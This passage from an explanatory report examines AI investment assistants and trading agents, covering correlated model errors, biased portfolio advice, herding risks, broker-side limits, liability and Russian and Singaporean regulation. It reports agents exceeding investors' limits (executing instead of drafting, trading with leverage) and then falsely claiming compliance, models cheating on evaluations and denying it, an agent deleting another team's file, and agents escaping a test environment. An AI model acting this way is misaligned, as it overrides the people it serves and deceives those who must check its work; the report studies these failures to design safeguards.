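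There is little evidence on how many people search for approval in this way. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did not turn to AI more often on tasks where it tended to reinforce their initial leanings. That is mildly reassuring, but deciding when to consult a chatbot is different from trying another after the first has objected.

### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same errors. They used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. Including correct answers would have been misleading, because two accurate models often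 agree simply by being right.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models chose among wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

A second wrong answer can help an investor if it differs from the first, because the disagreement is a warning to look further. On Helm, she would get that warning in 40% of cases where both models were wrong, compared with 67% if the models chose among the wrong answers at random. Some of the matching errors may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, but the investor misses the warning either way.

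Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by 7.6. One Google model and one from Writer had no publicly known connection but gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for the developer. If this pattern has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes than those in the study, but a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

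Asking one AI to check another's work has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. If Anna pastes one assistant's advice into another and asks whether it is right, the second will tend to miss the mistakes they share.

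A third test was closer to judging an investment plan, since it had no answer key. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

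An investor looking for one approval is in the same position as those applicants. If the models judge plans similarly, she is less likely to find one that endorses a plan the others reject, so the 78.4% in the example above is probably too high for real models. But if the models share a bias towards her plan, she could collect 20 endorsements and mistakenly believe she had checked it thoroughly.

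These tests did not include a user's opinions, which can cause agents to share more errors. If Anna tells three assistants that she is optimistic about steel, her opinion may bias all three toward agreeing with her.

A second agent should help most when the first has a fault that the second doesn't share, such as an instruction to sell something. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank stood to gain made no difference. A second assistant without that instruction would probably have favoured the better fund, and the disagreement would have given people a reason to compare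 the fees.

### The portfolios that models recommend

Different models also show similar biases when they recommend investments. Winder and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for people aged 15, 30 or 50 with a low, medium or high appetite for risk. They made each request ten times, 270 in all, and compared the answers with a cheap fund that holds shares from around the world.

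| Share of the money | Models' portfolios | World fund |
|---|---|---|
| American shares, as a share of all shares | over 93% | 59% |
| Three of the most heavily traded assets of the previous three months | up to 28% | 9% |
| Single shares and other actively managed investments | over 51% | none |

The models also put more than the world fund did into technology and into companies whose sales rise and fall with the economy. An investor who compared the three would have found that they agreed about America and might have taken this as confirmation.

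Portfolios requested without management fees still had over 48% in active investments and tilted no less towards heavily traded assets. The main tests used models that are now several generations old. When Winder and colleagues repeated the request with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tilts remained and the portfolios were more concentrated in a few industries. Requests in English and in dollars may have contributed to the tilt towards American assets, so a Russian asking about roubles might see less of it.

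A tilt is a risk, but it does not always lead to a loss. Over the 18 months from July 2023, the ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios earned about as much for their risk as the world fund, while Copilot's did worse. Winder and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to a boom in technology shares, which a later investor cannot count on.

More recently, *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), by Bruce Carlin, Ryan Israelsen and Christopher Wazzan, found similar patterns in share recommendations collected from several models every day. The resulting portfolios were undiversified and favoured large companies, shares that had recently risen and shares that were expensive relative to the companies' book value. They did not earn significantly more than other portfolios of the same style. Media attention was the main influence on which shares the models named, so a second model influenced by the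 same coverage is a poor check on the first.

Christian Fieberg and his co-authors reached a more favourable conclusion in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They asked 32 models to suggest portfolios for 64 kinds of investor, who differed in traits such as home country, experience and risk tolerance. The advice, especially from larger models, was generally suitable and varied with the client, though some results suggested a bias towards the client's own country. That bias would steer a Russian client away from American shares.

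The strongest evidence in favour of AI advice comes from real accounts at an American wealth-management platform, which introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, linked clients' conversations to their trades and estimated the assistant's effect from differences in when clients adopted it. Adoption increased investment in index funds relative to individual shares by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return that clients gave up through poor diversification by 0.43 points on average, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified.

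This is compatible with Winder and colleagues' results, because the two studies make different comparisons. A model's portfolio can be worse than a world fund and still be much better than Anna's holding in a single steelmaker. The assistant in Baldinger's study also worked inside a platform that held clients' accounts, and Gupta (2026), in *Your Portfolio on AI*, credits the improvement to personalised advice, though Gupta supervised the research and is not a neutral judge of it. Clients also chose when to start using the assistant, and some may have done so because they already meant to tidy up their portfolios. Still, the clients traded with real money, and on average the assistant did not simply approve what they already held.

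### How many investors use AI, and how many ask around

Surveys give very different figures for investors' use of AI, largely because they ask about different things:

- **Choosing investments.** In eToro's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025), 19% of 11,000 investors in 13 countries used AI to pick or change investments, up from 13% a year earlier.
- **Supporting decisions.** Fidelity International found that 23% of British private investors did this, according to International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*. The share was 36% among those aged 18 to 34 and 5% among those over 55.
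- **Looking up information.** Evidence Investor cites an Opinium survey from July 2026 in which 54% of 836 British investors had done so.
- **Asking any question about investing.** SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026), based on 1,000 American adults, puts this at three in four investors. Of those who used AI, 86% had made a decision based on what it produced.

Russian figures vary in the same way. Миронов reported that 63.4% of investors told Frank RG and VTB they used AI, in a sample of 1,100 from cities of at least 100,000 people. ПРАЙМ reported in July that about 18% of Russians overall used AI to find out what banks, brokers and other financial firms were offering. The marketing group RW+ found that 30% of Russian AI users had taken a financial step on AI advice, according to CNews' *RW+: 30% российских пользователей ИИ совершали финансовое действие по совету нейросети* (2026).

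No published survey seems to measure how many AI systems an investor consults, so Mamuta's "most" is unsupported. The nearest evidence is a VTB survey of 1,500 residents of large Russian cities, which the Pskov news site ПЛН reported in November. It found that 65% had asked AI about money, though only about a fifth had asked it to help choose shares, bonds or funds. More than 60% said they had rechecked the answers, and almost half then went to a specialist.

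That is a better habit than the one Mamuta described, if people do what they say. Specialists make mistakes too, but they are less likely to make the same ones as a chatbot. VTB employs such specialists and published the survey ahead of its own investment forum, so it had some interest in the result. Only 1% of those who had acted on AI advice reported losing money, but that probably reflects people's memories and recent luck more than the quality of the advice.

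### From one investor to the market

The central bank warned in its Financial Stability Review that prices could swing more if agents react in the same way. A simple calculation shows how much this might deepen a fall.

Suppose bad news takes 4% off a share, and each 1% fall leads agents to sell enough to take off another 0.5%. The first fall causes a second of 2%, which causes a third of 1%, and so on. If *s* is the first fall and *k* is the further fall that each 1% causes, the total is

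*s* + *ks* + *k*²*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *k*)

for any *k* below 1. Here that makes 8%, twice the original fall.

Differences among clients reduce *k*. If only 60% of the agents sell, 20% buy because their clients are saving for retirement and want cheaper shares, and the rest do nothing, then net selling is 40% of what it was, assuming they all trade similar amounts. *k* drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and the total fall is 5%. The balance between sellers and buyers matters much more than the number of agents.

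Nobody has yet observed AI agents deepening a crash in this way. Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* (2026) uses a simulation by the financial economist Andrew Lo and his colleagues because AI-driven investing does not yet make up a major share of the market. The available evidence is mixed and concerns smaller effects.

*ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes research showing that, since ChatGPT appeared, private investors have traded more like professionals around the time companies report results. This may be because they are better informed. But a market also needs people willing to buy when professionals sell, and there could be fewer of them if everyone interprets the results the same way.

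The effect also seems to depend on where investors talk. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (2025) compares two websites. On Seeking Alpha, which publishes articles about shares, AI use was associated with better information and less disagreement among users. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky bets, AI use tended to rise after private investors rushed to buy, and was linked to the spread of moods between users.

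Fan Wu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and his co-authors examined 1.7 million questions about shares on a large Chinese AI platform. Wu told CUHK Business School that AI repeats the market's existing mood and does not move trading by itself, but that users who trust the answers and act together could push a price up. Many users in the study began with broad questions, such as which shares to watch, and later asked more specific ones, according to HEC Paris. This is somewhat reassuring, because users are less likely to get much the same answer when they ask about different companies' debts than when they ask which share to buy.

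Recommendations also vary with clients' goals. In Winder and colleagues' tests, the share of money in heavily traded assets ranged from 0.67% for some cautious investors to 38.18% for some who wanted risk. Agents that took such differences into account need not give everyone the same order in a falling market. A model's answers also vary a little at random, but if it repeats its recommendation about nine times in ten, most of its users will still get the same one.

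Using a wider range of models is another possible remedy. Веденеева, a Moscow tax adviser, called for this in an interview with Агентство «Москва» and described the danger as machines acting in step. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using different brands would not be enough, because their models may still make the same mistakes.

Professional investors could also limit the damage by buying what the agents sell too cheaply. Alsahli's *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha* (2026) treats herding by AI users as a possible source of profit for fund managers. Such buying may help less in Moscow, where private investors have done most of the share trading since foreign funds left in 2022.

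Russian investors can also end up acting alike because they use the same broker's AI service. More than 210,000 people use VTB's "Smart Portfolio", which helps clients build over 30,000 portfolios a week, according to РБК's *Каждый третий инвестор ВТБ использует ИИ для сбора портфеля* (2026). The portfolios may differ a good deal if the service matches them to clients' goals, but a mistake in its method could still reach thousands of accounts within days, including those of clients who never asked a chatbot for advice.

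## Do agents keep to the limits investors set?

Even an investor who resists flattery needs the agent to follow her instructions. The Bank of Russia tested this with real money. In half of the cases, the agents exceeded their limits and reported that they had stayed within them.

### The Bank of Russia's experiment

Mamuta described the test on 19 November 2026 at a conference in Yekaterinburg held by NAUFOR, the Russian brokers' association. The Bank's supervisors had given small sums to several agents that anyone can download to manage a portfolio, ПРАЙМ reported. Mamuta called the agents' advice excellent and their analysis broadly good, but problems began when the supervisors let them trade.

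In Mamuta's first example, the supervisors told an agent to draft an order without executing it, and it executed the order. In his second, they told another agent to trade only within the account's balance. It traded with leverage of four, using borrowed money to hold far more than the account could pay for, and behaved as if it had stayed within the balance. When someone asked why it had lied, it answered that it had acted in the client's interest: "I knew it would be better for him." Mamuta concluded that there should be at least "double responsibility" for what agents do.

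The agent's explanation deserves little weight. A language model can write a plausible reason for its earlier behaviour without describing the real cause. The question also assumed that the agent had lied, and models often accept a user's premise. An agent that had misread the account could have given the same reply. Many brokers show a client's cash balance close to her buying power, which includes money she could borrow, and an agent might confuse the two. Its claim to have stayed within the balance would still be false, and the client would owe just as much.

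Mamuta's praise for the agents' advice neither supports nor contradicts his October warning about flattery, because a supervisor who asks a neutral question gives a model no opinion to agree with.

In the remarks ПРАЙМ quotes, Mamuta did not name the agents or give the number of times the supervisors ran them, the wording of the instructions, or the profit or loss. Without the number of runs, it is hard to know how far to trust the 50%. If the agents broke their limits in two runs out of four, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93% (a 95% confidence interval). With 50 breaches in 100 runs, the range would be 40% to 60%.

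The wording of the instructions and the tools available to the agent could matter too. An agent asked to draft an order might send it to the exchange if its only tool for orders does that, whereas an agent with a separate drafting tool might have obeyed.

Mamuta called the experiment controlled, but he mentioned no comparison group, such as people working under the same instructions, so he probably meant that supervisors watched it closely. Even so, two clear breaches are enough to show that ordinary products can fail this way with real money, though they don't give Anna a failure rate she could apply to her own agent.

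### What leverage of four does to an account

Suppose Anna has 100,000 roubles in her account. If "leverage of four" means that the total position is four times the client's own funds, an agent using that leverage would borrow 300,000 from the broker to buy steel shares worth 400,000.

If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth 360,000 roubles. The debt is still 300,000, so Anna has 60,000 left and has lost 40% of her money. If they fall by 25%, they are worth 300,000, just enough to repay the broker, and she has lost everything. If the agent had stayed within the balance, the same falls would have cost her 10,000 and 25,000 roubles.

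With leverage *L*, an investor loses a share *L* × *d* of her own money when the price falls by a share *d*, and all of it once *d* reaches 1/*L*. Mamuta may instead have meant a loan of four times the client's funds. The position would then be 500,000 roubles, and she would lose all her own money if the price fell by 20%.

Leverage also rises as the price falls. After the 10% drop, Anna has 60,000 roubles of her own money in shares worth 360,000, so her leverage is now six. Brokers normally sell a client's shares when the client's own funds run too low. That usually prevents an unpaid debt, but Anna would no longer own the shares if the price recovered. If the price instead drops 30% overnight, the sale comes too late and she owes the broker 20,000 roubles. She also pays interest on the loan even if the price doesn't move. At 20% a year, that would be 5,000 roubles a month, or 5% of what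 she started with.

If the shares had risen by 10%, Anna would have made 40,000 roubles before interest and might have thanked the agent. A client who sees only a profit has little reason to check whether the agent borrowed money. The missing profit figures matter less than they seem to, because a breach that made money exposed the client to the same risk as one that lost it.

### How this differs from flattery

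When a flattering assistant gives Anna poor advice, she can still see the advice and decide whether to follow it. An agent that breaks a limit she set overrides a decision she has already made, and if it then reports that it obeyed, the conversation gives her no reason to check.

Mamuta's exception for routine trades that the investor understands doesn't account for agents that depart from their instructions. Anna may fully understand the monthly purchase she ordered, but the agent may still make a different one. The exception should also require that she can find out what the agent did without asking it.

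Flattery and false reports of staying within limits may have a common cause in training, though this is only a hypothesis. Raters who favour pleasing answers may also prefer a report that the job was finished within the limits to an admission that it was not. If they see the report but not the investor's account, they would reward a false report. Training could then teach a model to produce whatever looks good to the reader, whether that is praise in a conversation or a clean report after a trade.

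InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. This suggests that one kind of bad behavior can lead to others, but the research began with cheating, so it does not show that flattery leads agents to break investors' limits.

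The link between flattery and breaking limits is also open to doubt, because flattery defers to the client, while the agent that borrowed money put its own judgement above hers. An agent that strongly sought her approval might follow her limits exactly. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving the same models a flattery test and a trading test with strict limits. If the two behaviours share causes, the models that flatter most should also break the most limits, and training a model to flatter less should reduce its breaches.

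### How often agents break rules in other tests

The closest parallel to the Bank's result comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with a defined scope and rules, without prompting them to cheat. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited.

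All five models tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊*. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others attacked systems that were not part of the exercise. AISI used another model to find the cheating and warned that it may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

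Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. Mamuta described the same combination. AISI also checked the reasoning that models write out before they act, but this did not reveal every case either. The institute cautioned that cheating does not prove a model intends to deceive in the way a person might.

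Some models recognised a rule and broke it anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out, while Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable. This resembles the trading agent's claim that it knew what was better for the client. Clearer instructions alone are therefore less likely to solve the problem.

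Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the American security company launched in December 2026, has more recent figures for 20 models. The test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
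| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts both crossing a boundary and tampering with the program that scores the task as cheating. It describes an agent whose task was to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

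With differences this large, the Bank's 50% could depend almost entirely on which agents the supervisors chose. An even mixture of the best and worst models in the table would cheat in about 32% of runs, though no single model in the mixture would cheat at that rate. InternetUA reported that models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose weights anyone can download, were also among the worst. The agents in the Bank's test were downloadable too, but a downloadable agent can run on a closed model such as GPT, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

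Neither AISI nor Gray Swan tested trading, and both set tasks in which breaking a rule could help. An order to buy ten shares of a named company gives an agent less reason to break one. Even so, if an agent broke a limit in 0.8% of its tasks and did one task a week, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 1 − 0.992⁵², or about 34%. At a rate of 4.1%, it would be 89%.

Agents may not behave the same way when more money is involved. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) argues that cheating on small tasks is a sign of worse behaviour in serious ones. The Bank used small sums, so its test cannot show how agents would behave with a million-rouble account.

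Breaches also happen outside planned tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases of agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. The list doesn't measure how common such cases are, because METR set out to find them, but it is evidence that agents exceeding their instructions and then concealing it is a recognised pattern beyond the Bank's experiment.

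Live trading contests between models mostly measure profit, not whether agents keep to an investor's limits. In the best known, Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in October 2025 to trade cryptocurrency futures for about two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished roughly 22% up, and GPT-5 lost more than 60%. Nof1 allowed leverage, so a model could borrow heavily without breaking the rules. It ranked the models by profit, and two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck.

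A contest could measure how well AI agents keep to limits if the organisers set each model different limits and counted the breaches. It would not need real money. Vedomosti reported in June that the Moscow Exchange had already analysed how AI agents trade on a virtual market. On such a market, the Bank could repeat its experiment thousands of times and vary one instruction at a time.

### Limits and records that the broker keeps

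When Anna types "do not borrow" into a chat, she relies on the model to follow the instruction. If she switches off borrowing at the broker, the broker's computer rejects any order she lacks the cash to pay for, whether the agent misread her balance, overrode her instruction or followed one planted on a web page.

Several instructions have an equivalent that a broker can enforce, though not every broker offers all of them:

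| What the investor tells the agent | What the broker can enforce |
|---|---|
| Draft the order but do not place it | A digital key that cannot send orders |
| Trade within the balance | No borrowing on the account |
| Leave the cash where it is | No access to withdrawals |
| Keep steel below a tenth of the portfolio | A cap on holdings in one company |
| Buy only sound companies | Nothing precise |

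The first two would have stopped both breaches Mamuta described. Some brokers already offer part of this, such as T-Investments' access settings and ThinkMarkets' block on withdrawals.

A cap has to cover the total position, not just each order. If the broker limits each order to 20,000 roubles but allows borrowing, an agent can still build up a position of 400,000 roubles with 20 orders. The number of trades in a day may also need a limit, because an agent that stays within every other limit can still spend a client's money on commissions.

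Another safeguard is having the client confirm each trade, but it works only if the broker requires it. B2BROKER's *Full-access safety*, the instructions for a trading platform, describes two ways to use an agent. The chat inside the platform asks the client to confirm each trade. An outside agent with full access can place, cancel and close orders without confirmation, and the client cannot reverse these actions. The client grants full access through a single consent screen, which someone in a hurry could easily approve without noticing the difference.

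Confirmation also works badly if the client sees only the agent's summary. "Buy steel shares as agreed" could describe an order for 40,000 roubles or 400,000. The broker should use its own app to show Anna the size of the order and any borrowing, and to ask for her approval.

Even technical barriers can fail. In July 2026, InternetUA reported, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. A retail investor's agent is unlikely to attack a broker, and the agent that borrowed money in the Bank's experiment didn't need to if the account allowed borrowing. A more ordinary risk is that an agent with access to Anna's browser could switch borrowing back on while she is logged in to her broker. The broker can prevent this by requiring a code from a separate device before it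 loosens any limit.

The Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026) announced recommendations in June for financial firms, describing possible attacks on AI systems and ways to defend against them. An agent may break its client's limit without being attacked, so these defences would not be enough to keep agents within limits.

Because limits cannot cover everything, the broker's records are important too. A client who wants to know whether her agent borrowed money should check her account rather than ask the agent. In the example above, the broker's records would show shares worth 400,000 roubles and a debt of 300,000, whatever the agent had reported. nonnname's *T-Invest MCP Server*, an unofficial connector for T-Investments, includes tools that let programs read an account's positions and its use of borrowed money. A separate program with no power to trade could compare these with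 the client's limits every hour and alert her to a breach. It should use simple arithmetic rather than a second language model, which might miss the breach.

A broker that enforces limits would also learn how often agents try to exceed them, since its computer has to reject each attempt. If the broker recorded which model sent each rejected order, it could publish each model's breach rate across thousands of real accounts without relying on the agents' own reports.

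## Who is responsible, and what rules apply

Suppose Anna connects ChatGPT to her brokerage account, which is run by a different company. The agent buys steel shares with leverage of four, against her instructions. The price falls by 10%, and she loses 40,000 roubles.

Without the borrowing, Anna would have lost 10,000, so the breach cost her 30,000. If she had told the agent only to draft an order, the breach would have cost her the whole 40,000. To set damages, a court would normally compare her actual loss with what she would have lost if the agent had followed her instructions, so she needs a record of those instructions as well as of the trade.

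A week after T-Investments opened its accounts to AI agents, Vedomosti ran a column on who is responsible for trades made by AI. Russian law has general rules on contracts, damages and brokers that a court could apply to an agent, but how it would do so is partly guesswork. The Bank of Russia asked in its Financial Stability Review whether the existing rules were enough.

### Who might have to pay

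Anna bears the loss unless she can recover it from someone else. Brokerage contracts usually treat an order sent with the client's digital key as the client's own. If a human representative trades without authority, Russian civil law generally makes the representative a party to the deal unless the client approves it. A program has no legal personality and no money, so Anna can't use that rule to recover the loss from it. The stranger who sold the shares on the exchange did nothing wrong, and Anna normally can't return them.

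Anna's claim against the broker depends on whether it broke a duty of its own. A broker must carry out clients' orders in good faith, but it does not generally have to judge whether an order is wise. Anna would have a good case if the broker had accepted an order from a read-only key or skipped a confirmation it had promised. She might also have one if it had lent her money without giving her the test that inexperienced investors must pass. For some purchases made without the required test, the broker must by law buy the securities back if the client asks. The broker then bears a loss it could have prevented by following a simple procedure.

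A claim against the developer would be harder to pursue. OpenAI's standard terms have limited its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. If Anna pays $20 a month, the limit is $240, or about 20,000 roubles at the exchange rate of September 2026. A Russian court might refuse to apply that limit to a consumer, but she would then have to enforce the judgment abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic have also left Russia off their lists of supported countries, so a Russian client may be breaking the terms just by using the service. A judgment against a Russian developer such as Yandex or Sber would be easier to enforce, but the case might be no easier to win.

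More than one party may be at fault. In November, Vedomosti summed up an expert discussion of AI agents' mistaken recommendations by saying that it is pointless to look for a single culprit. Russian courts can already reduce damages when the claimant contributed to the loss. If the broker had skipped the test but Anna had carelessly given the agent full access, a court could hold her responsible for a third of the 30,000 roubles and the broker for the rest.

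### When advice becomes a regulated recommendation

A registered investment adviser has duties that neither the broker carrying out orders nor the developer normally has. Russia introduced its current rules on investment advice in December 2018, through amendments to the law on the securities market. An adviser must be a Russian company or sole trader, join an industry self-regulatory body and be listed in the Bank of Russia's register.

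The law regulates "individual investment recommendations", which an adviser gives to a particular client, under an advisory contract, about particular securities and deals. The adviser must first establish what return the client expects, over what period, and, unless the client is a qualified investor, how large a loss the client can accept. The recommendation must match this investment profile and describe the risks.

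If Anna told a registered adviser that she needed her money in March and could lose no more than a tenth of it, the adviser would struggle to defend a recommendation to put it all into one steelmaker. She could complain to the Bank or sue for her losses. But she would have to show that the recommendation was unsuitable when the adviser gave it, because a suitable investment can also lose money.

A general-purpose assistant can give her the same recommendation without these duties. She has no advisory contract with its developer, and the developer is usually not on the register. A foreign developer would have to set up a Russian company to join it.

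Publishers and brokers often add that their material "is not an individual investment recommendation". The trade magazine Банковское обозрение (Banking Review) printed the phrase under the headline "Invest with AI" in April 2026. The disclaimer makes sense for an article that thousands of people read, but it is less convincing beneath an answer that discusses Anna's own portfolio and names a share for her to buy. A broker that offers an assistant giving such answers is closer to the regulated activity than the developer of a general chatbot, and has a reason to present the answers as analysis.

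The rules also don't cover flattery well. If Anna herself proposes investing in the steelmaker and the assistant calls her plan brilliant, it has approved a purchase without clearly recommending one. Even a registered adviser might argue that the decision was hers. European Union law handles this somewhat better because its definition of a personal recommendation includes a recommendation presented as suitable for the client. Approving a client's own plan could more easily meet that test, though a regulator would still have to show that the remark was a recommendation.

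### What the Bank of Russia has done

The Bank of Russia has mostly issued advice to financial firms. In July 2025 it published an ethics code for AI in finance. The code recommends that firms tell clients when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and let them speak to an employee instead. Clients should also be able to have an employee review a decision made with AI. Firms should see that any companies they work with that the Bank doesn't supervise follow the code too.

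That last recommendation could cover an AI developer that a broker hires, but probably not one whose program the client connects, because the broker did not hire that developer.

In November 2025 the Bank of Russia opened a consultation on AI in finance. In its consultation paper, the bank described agents as the main trend of the year and defined them as systems that make decisions and act without constant human control. It observed that most financial regulators preferred recommendations and collections of good practice to binding rules. Comments closed on 30 December.

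The results came out on 28 May 2026. The 112 respondents included banks, insurers, securities firms, industry associations and infrastructure organisations, according to Business Magazine's *CB Announces Soft Regulation and Trusted Data-Sharing Platforms for AI* (2026). That list does not mention investors or consumer groups. The firms' preference for light rules is unsurprising, since they would have to follow them, and it is weak evidence of what clients would choose.

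The Bank of Russia announced in *AI in finance* (2026) that it had settled on "soft regulation". It would remain technology-neutral, regulating an activity the same way whatever tool a firm uses, and would compile examples of how firms follow the ethics code. Neutrality could benefit clients if the Bank applied it to advice, because an assistant that does an adviser's work would then need to meet an adviser's duties.

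The recommendations that followed in June are about information security. Sostav called them the first document in which the Bank had systematised the risks of AI. They cover poisoned training data, leaks, planted instructions and false answers, among other dangers. Two points come close to Anna's case:

- **Human checks.** The Bank of Russia recommends that a person check automated operations in critical processes, such as payments, and be able to change the results. This applies where the firm itself has rated the security risk as high. For a trade on an exchange, the check would have to come before the order, since an employee cannot simply change a completed purchase.
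- **Contracts with suppliers.** A firm that buys an AI service should write the supplier's liability for security breaches into the contract, along with a duty to report weaknesses and incidents promptly.

Neither would clearly have helped Anna. She brought the agent herself, so her broker may have no contract with OpenAI in which to set terms. Her loss was also not clearly caused by a security breach, since nobody attacked the agent.

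In November, after describing the Bank's experiment with real money, Mamuta asked who would answer for an agent that broke its limits and said there should be at least "double responsibility", ПРАЙМ reported. The remark leaves unclear whose responsibility he meant. He may have meant that two parties should answer, such as the developer and the broker, that the client must take more care while the provider remains liable, or that penalties should be heavier.

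These readings would give Anna very different amounts. If the developer and broker were each liable for the whole 30,000 roubles, she could collect all of it from the broker, which would then have to recover a share from the developer. If each owed only half and the developer were abroad and out of reach, she would get 15,000. If "double" meant a larger fine paid to the state, she might get nothing.

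| Measure | Does it bind firms? | What it could do for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Law on the securities market | Yes | Requires a registered adviser's recommendation to suit her |
| Ethics code, July 2025 | No | Encourages her broker to offer a human review |
| Consultation results, May 2026 | No | Signal the Bank's preference for light regulation |
| Security recommendations, June 2026 | No | Encourage checks and clearer contracts with suppliers |
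| "Double responsibility", November 2026 | No | Nothing until the Bank turns it into a rule |

Non-binding advice can still have some force. A liability clause binds a supplier once it signs the contract, and few firms like to explain to their supervisor why they ignored a recommendation. But Anna cannot sue her broker simply for departing from the ethics code.

### The Bank's own AI helper

The Bank also plans to launch an AI helper for consumers in early 2027. The helper will read a contract using prompts that the Bank has verified and tell the customer what to look out for. At first it will cover deposits, mortgages, credit cards and comprehensive motor insurance, according to ПРАЙМ's *Банк России планирует запустить ИИ-помощника в начале 2027 года* (2026). Customers will be able to use it through banks' apps, websites and offline channels without downloading a separate program.

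A pilot with ten banks began in 2025. It was meant partly to check whether people of different ages and education levels understood the helper's notes, and whether the system could produce them reliably, ПРАЙМ reported. Mamuta said the notes would draw attention to additional or special conditions that affect the final result. In a deposit contract, for example, this could be a high interest rate that applies only for the first two months.

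The design avoids the most obvious route to flattery. The helper starts from a contract instead of the customer's opinion, and customers do not choose the questions it asks. They give it no plan to praise, and it cannot adapt its notes to beliefs they have not shared.

The Bank of Russia could check this by adding different customers' opinions to the same mortgage contract and seeing whether the warnings change. If a bank later let customers argue with the warnings in a chat window, the Bank of Russia would need to repeat the test with those conversations.

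A note that ignores the customer's circumstances can state that Anna will lose her interest if she closes a deposit early, but not that the deposit is wrong for her because she needs the money in March. The helper could safely ask her when she will need the money.

Mamuta described the notes as "equidistant" from all market participants, so that no bank would gain an advantage from its own built-in system. That addresses his concern in July that an assistant might serve the seller. However, a model can misread a contract even when the prompt is good. If it overlooked a fee, the customer might blame the bank that displayed the note or the central bank that approved the prompt. The central bank would do well to settle who is responsible before the launch, particularly as its approval will encourage people to trust the result.

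The helper will be voluntary at first. Mamuta expected to test it for about six months and then consider making it part of binding regulation. Its first four products do not include shares or funds, so it will not immediately offer an alternative to the agents he warned about in October. He said other kinds of financial firm would join later. A version for brokers could explain the cost of borrowing or the risks of a complex bond, but it would need a different design to judge a whole portfolio.

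### Singapore's checkpoint for agents

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has addressed the mechanics in more detail. On 3 July 2026 it published an approach called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which the Russian research centre Forum summarised in its regulatory news digest, *Глобальный контекст*.

SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and the action. The system first confirms that the agent appears in a register, much as under the Know Your Agent idea. It then compares the proposed action with a set of rules, which can come from the law, the firm's own policies, the terms of the product and the limits a user has set. A protected log records each decision. There are four possible outcomes:

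| Outcome | When it applies | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The action breaks a firm limit or is too risky | The agent tries to borrow after Anna has forbidden it |
| Escalate | The action is allowed but too risky for the agent to take alone | It wants to put half her money into steel |
| Execute | The action is within all limits | It makes her monthly purchase of a bond fund |
| Observe | The action may go ahead but fits a pattern that needs watching | It buys steel for the third time in a week |

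This would have stopped the trade in Anna's case, and the log would have helped her prove what happened. But MAS does not require firms to use SAFR, a reference design that creates no new supervisory duties, so on paper it binds firms no more than the Russian recommendations do. It is more useful to a broker, though, because an engineer could build from it.

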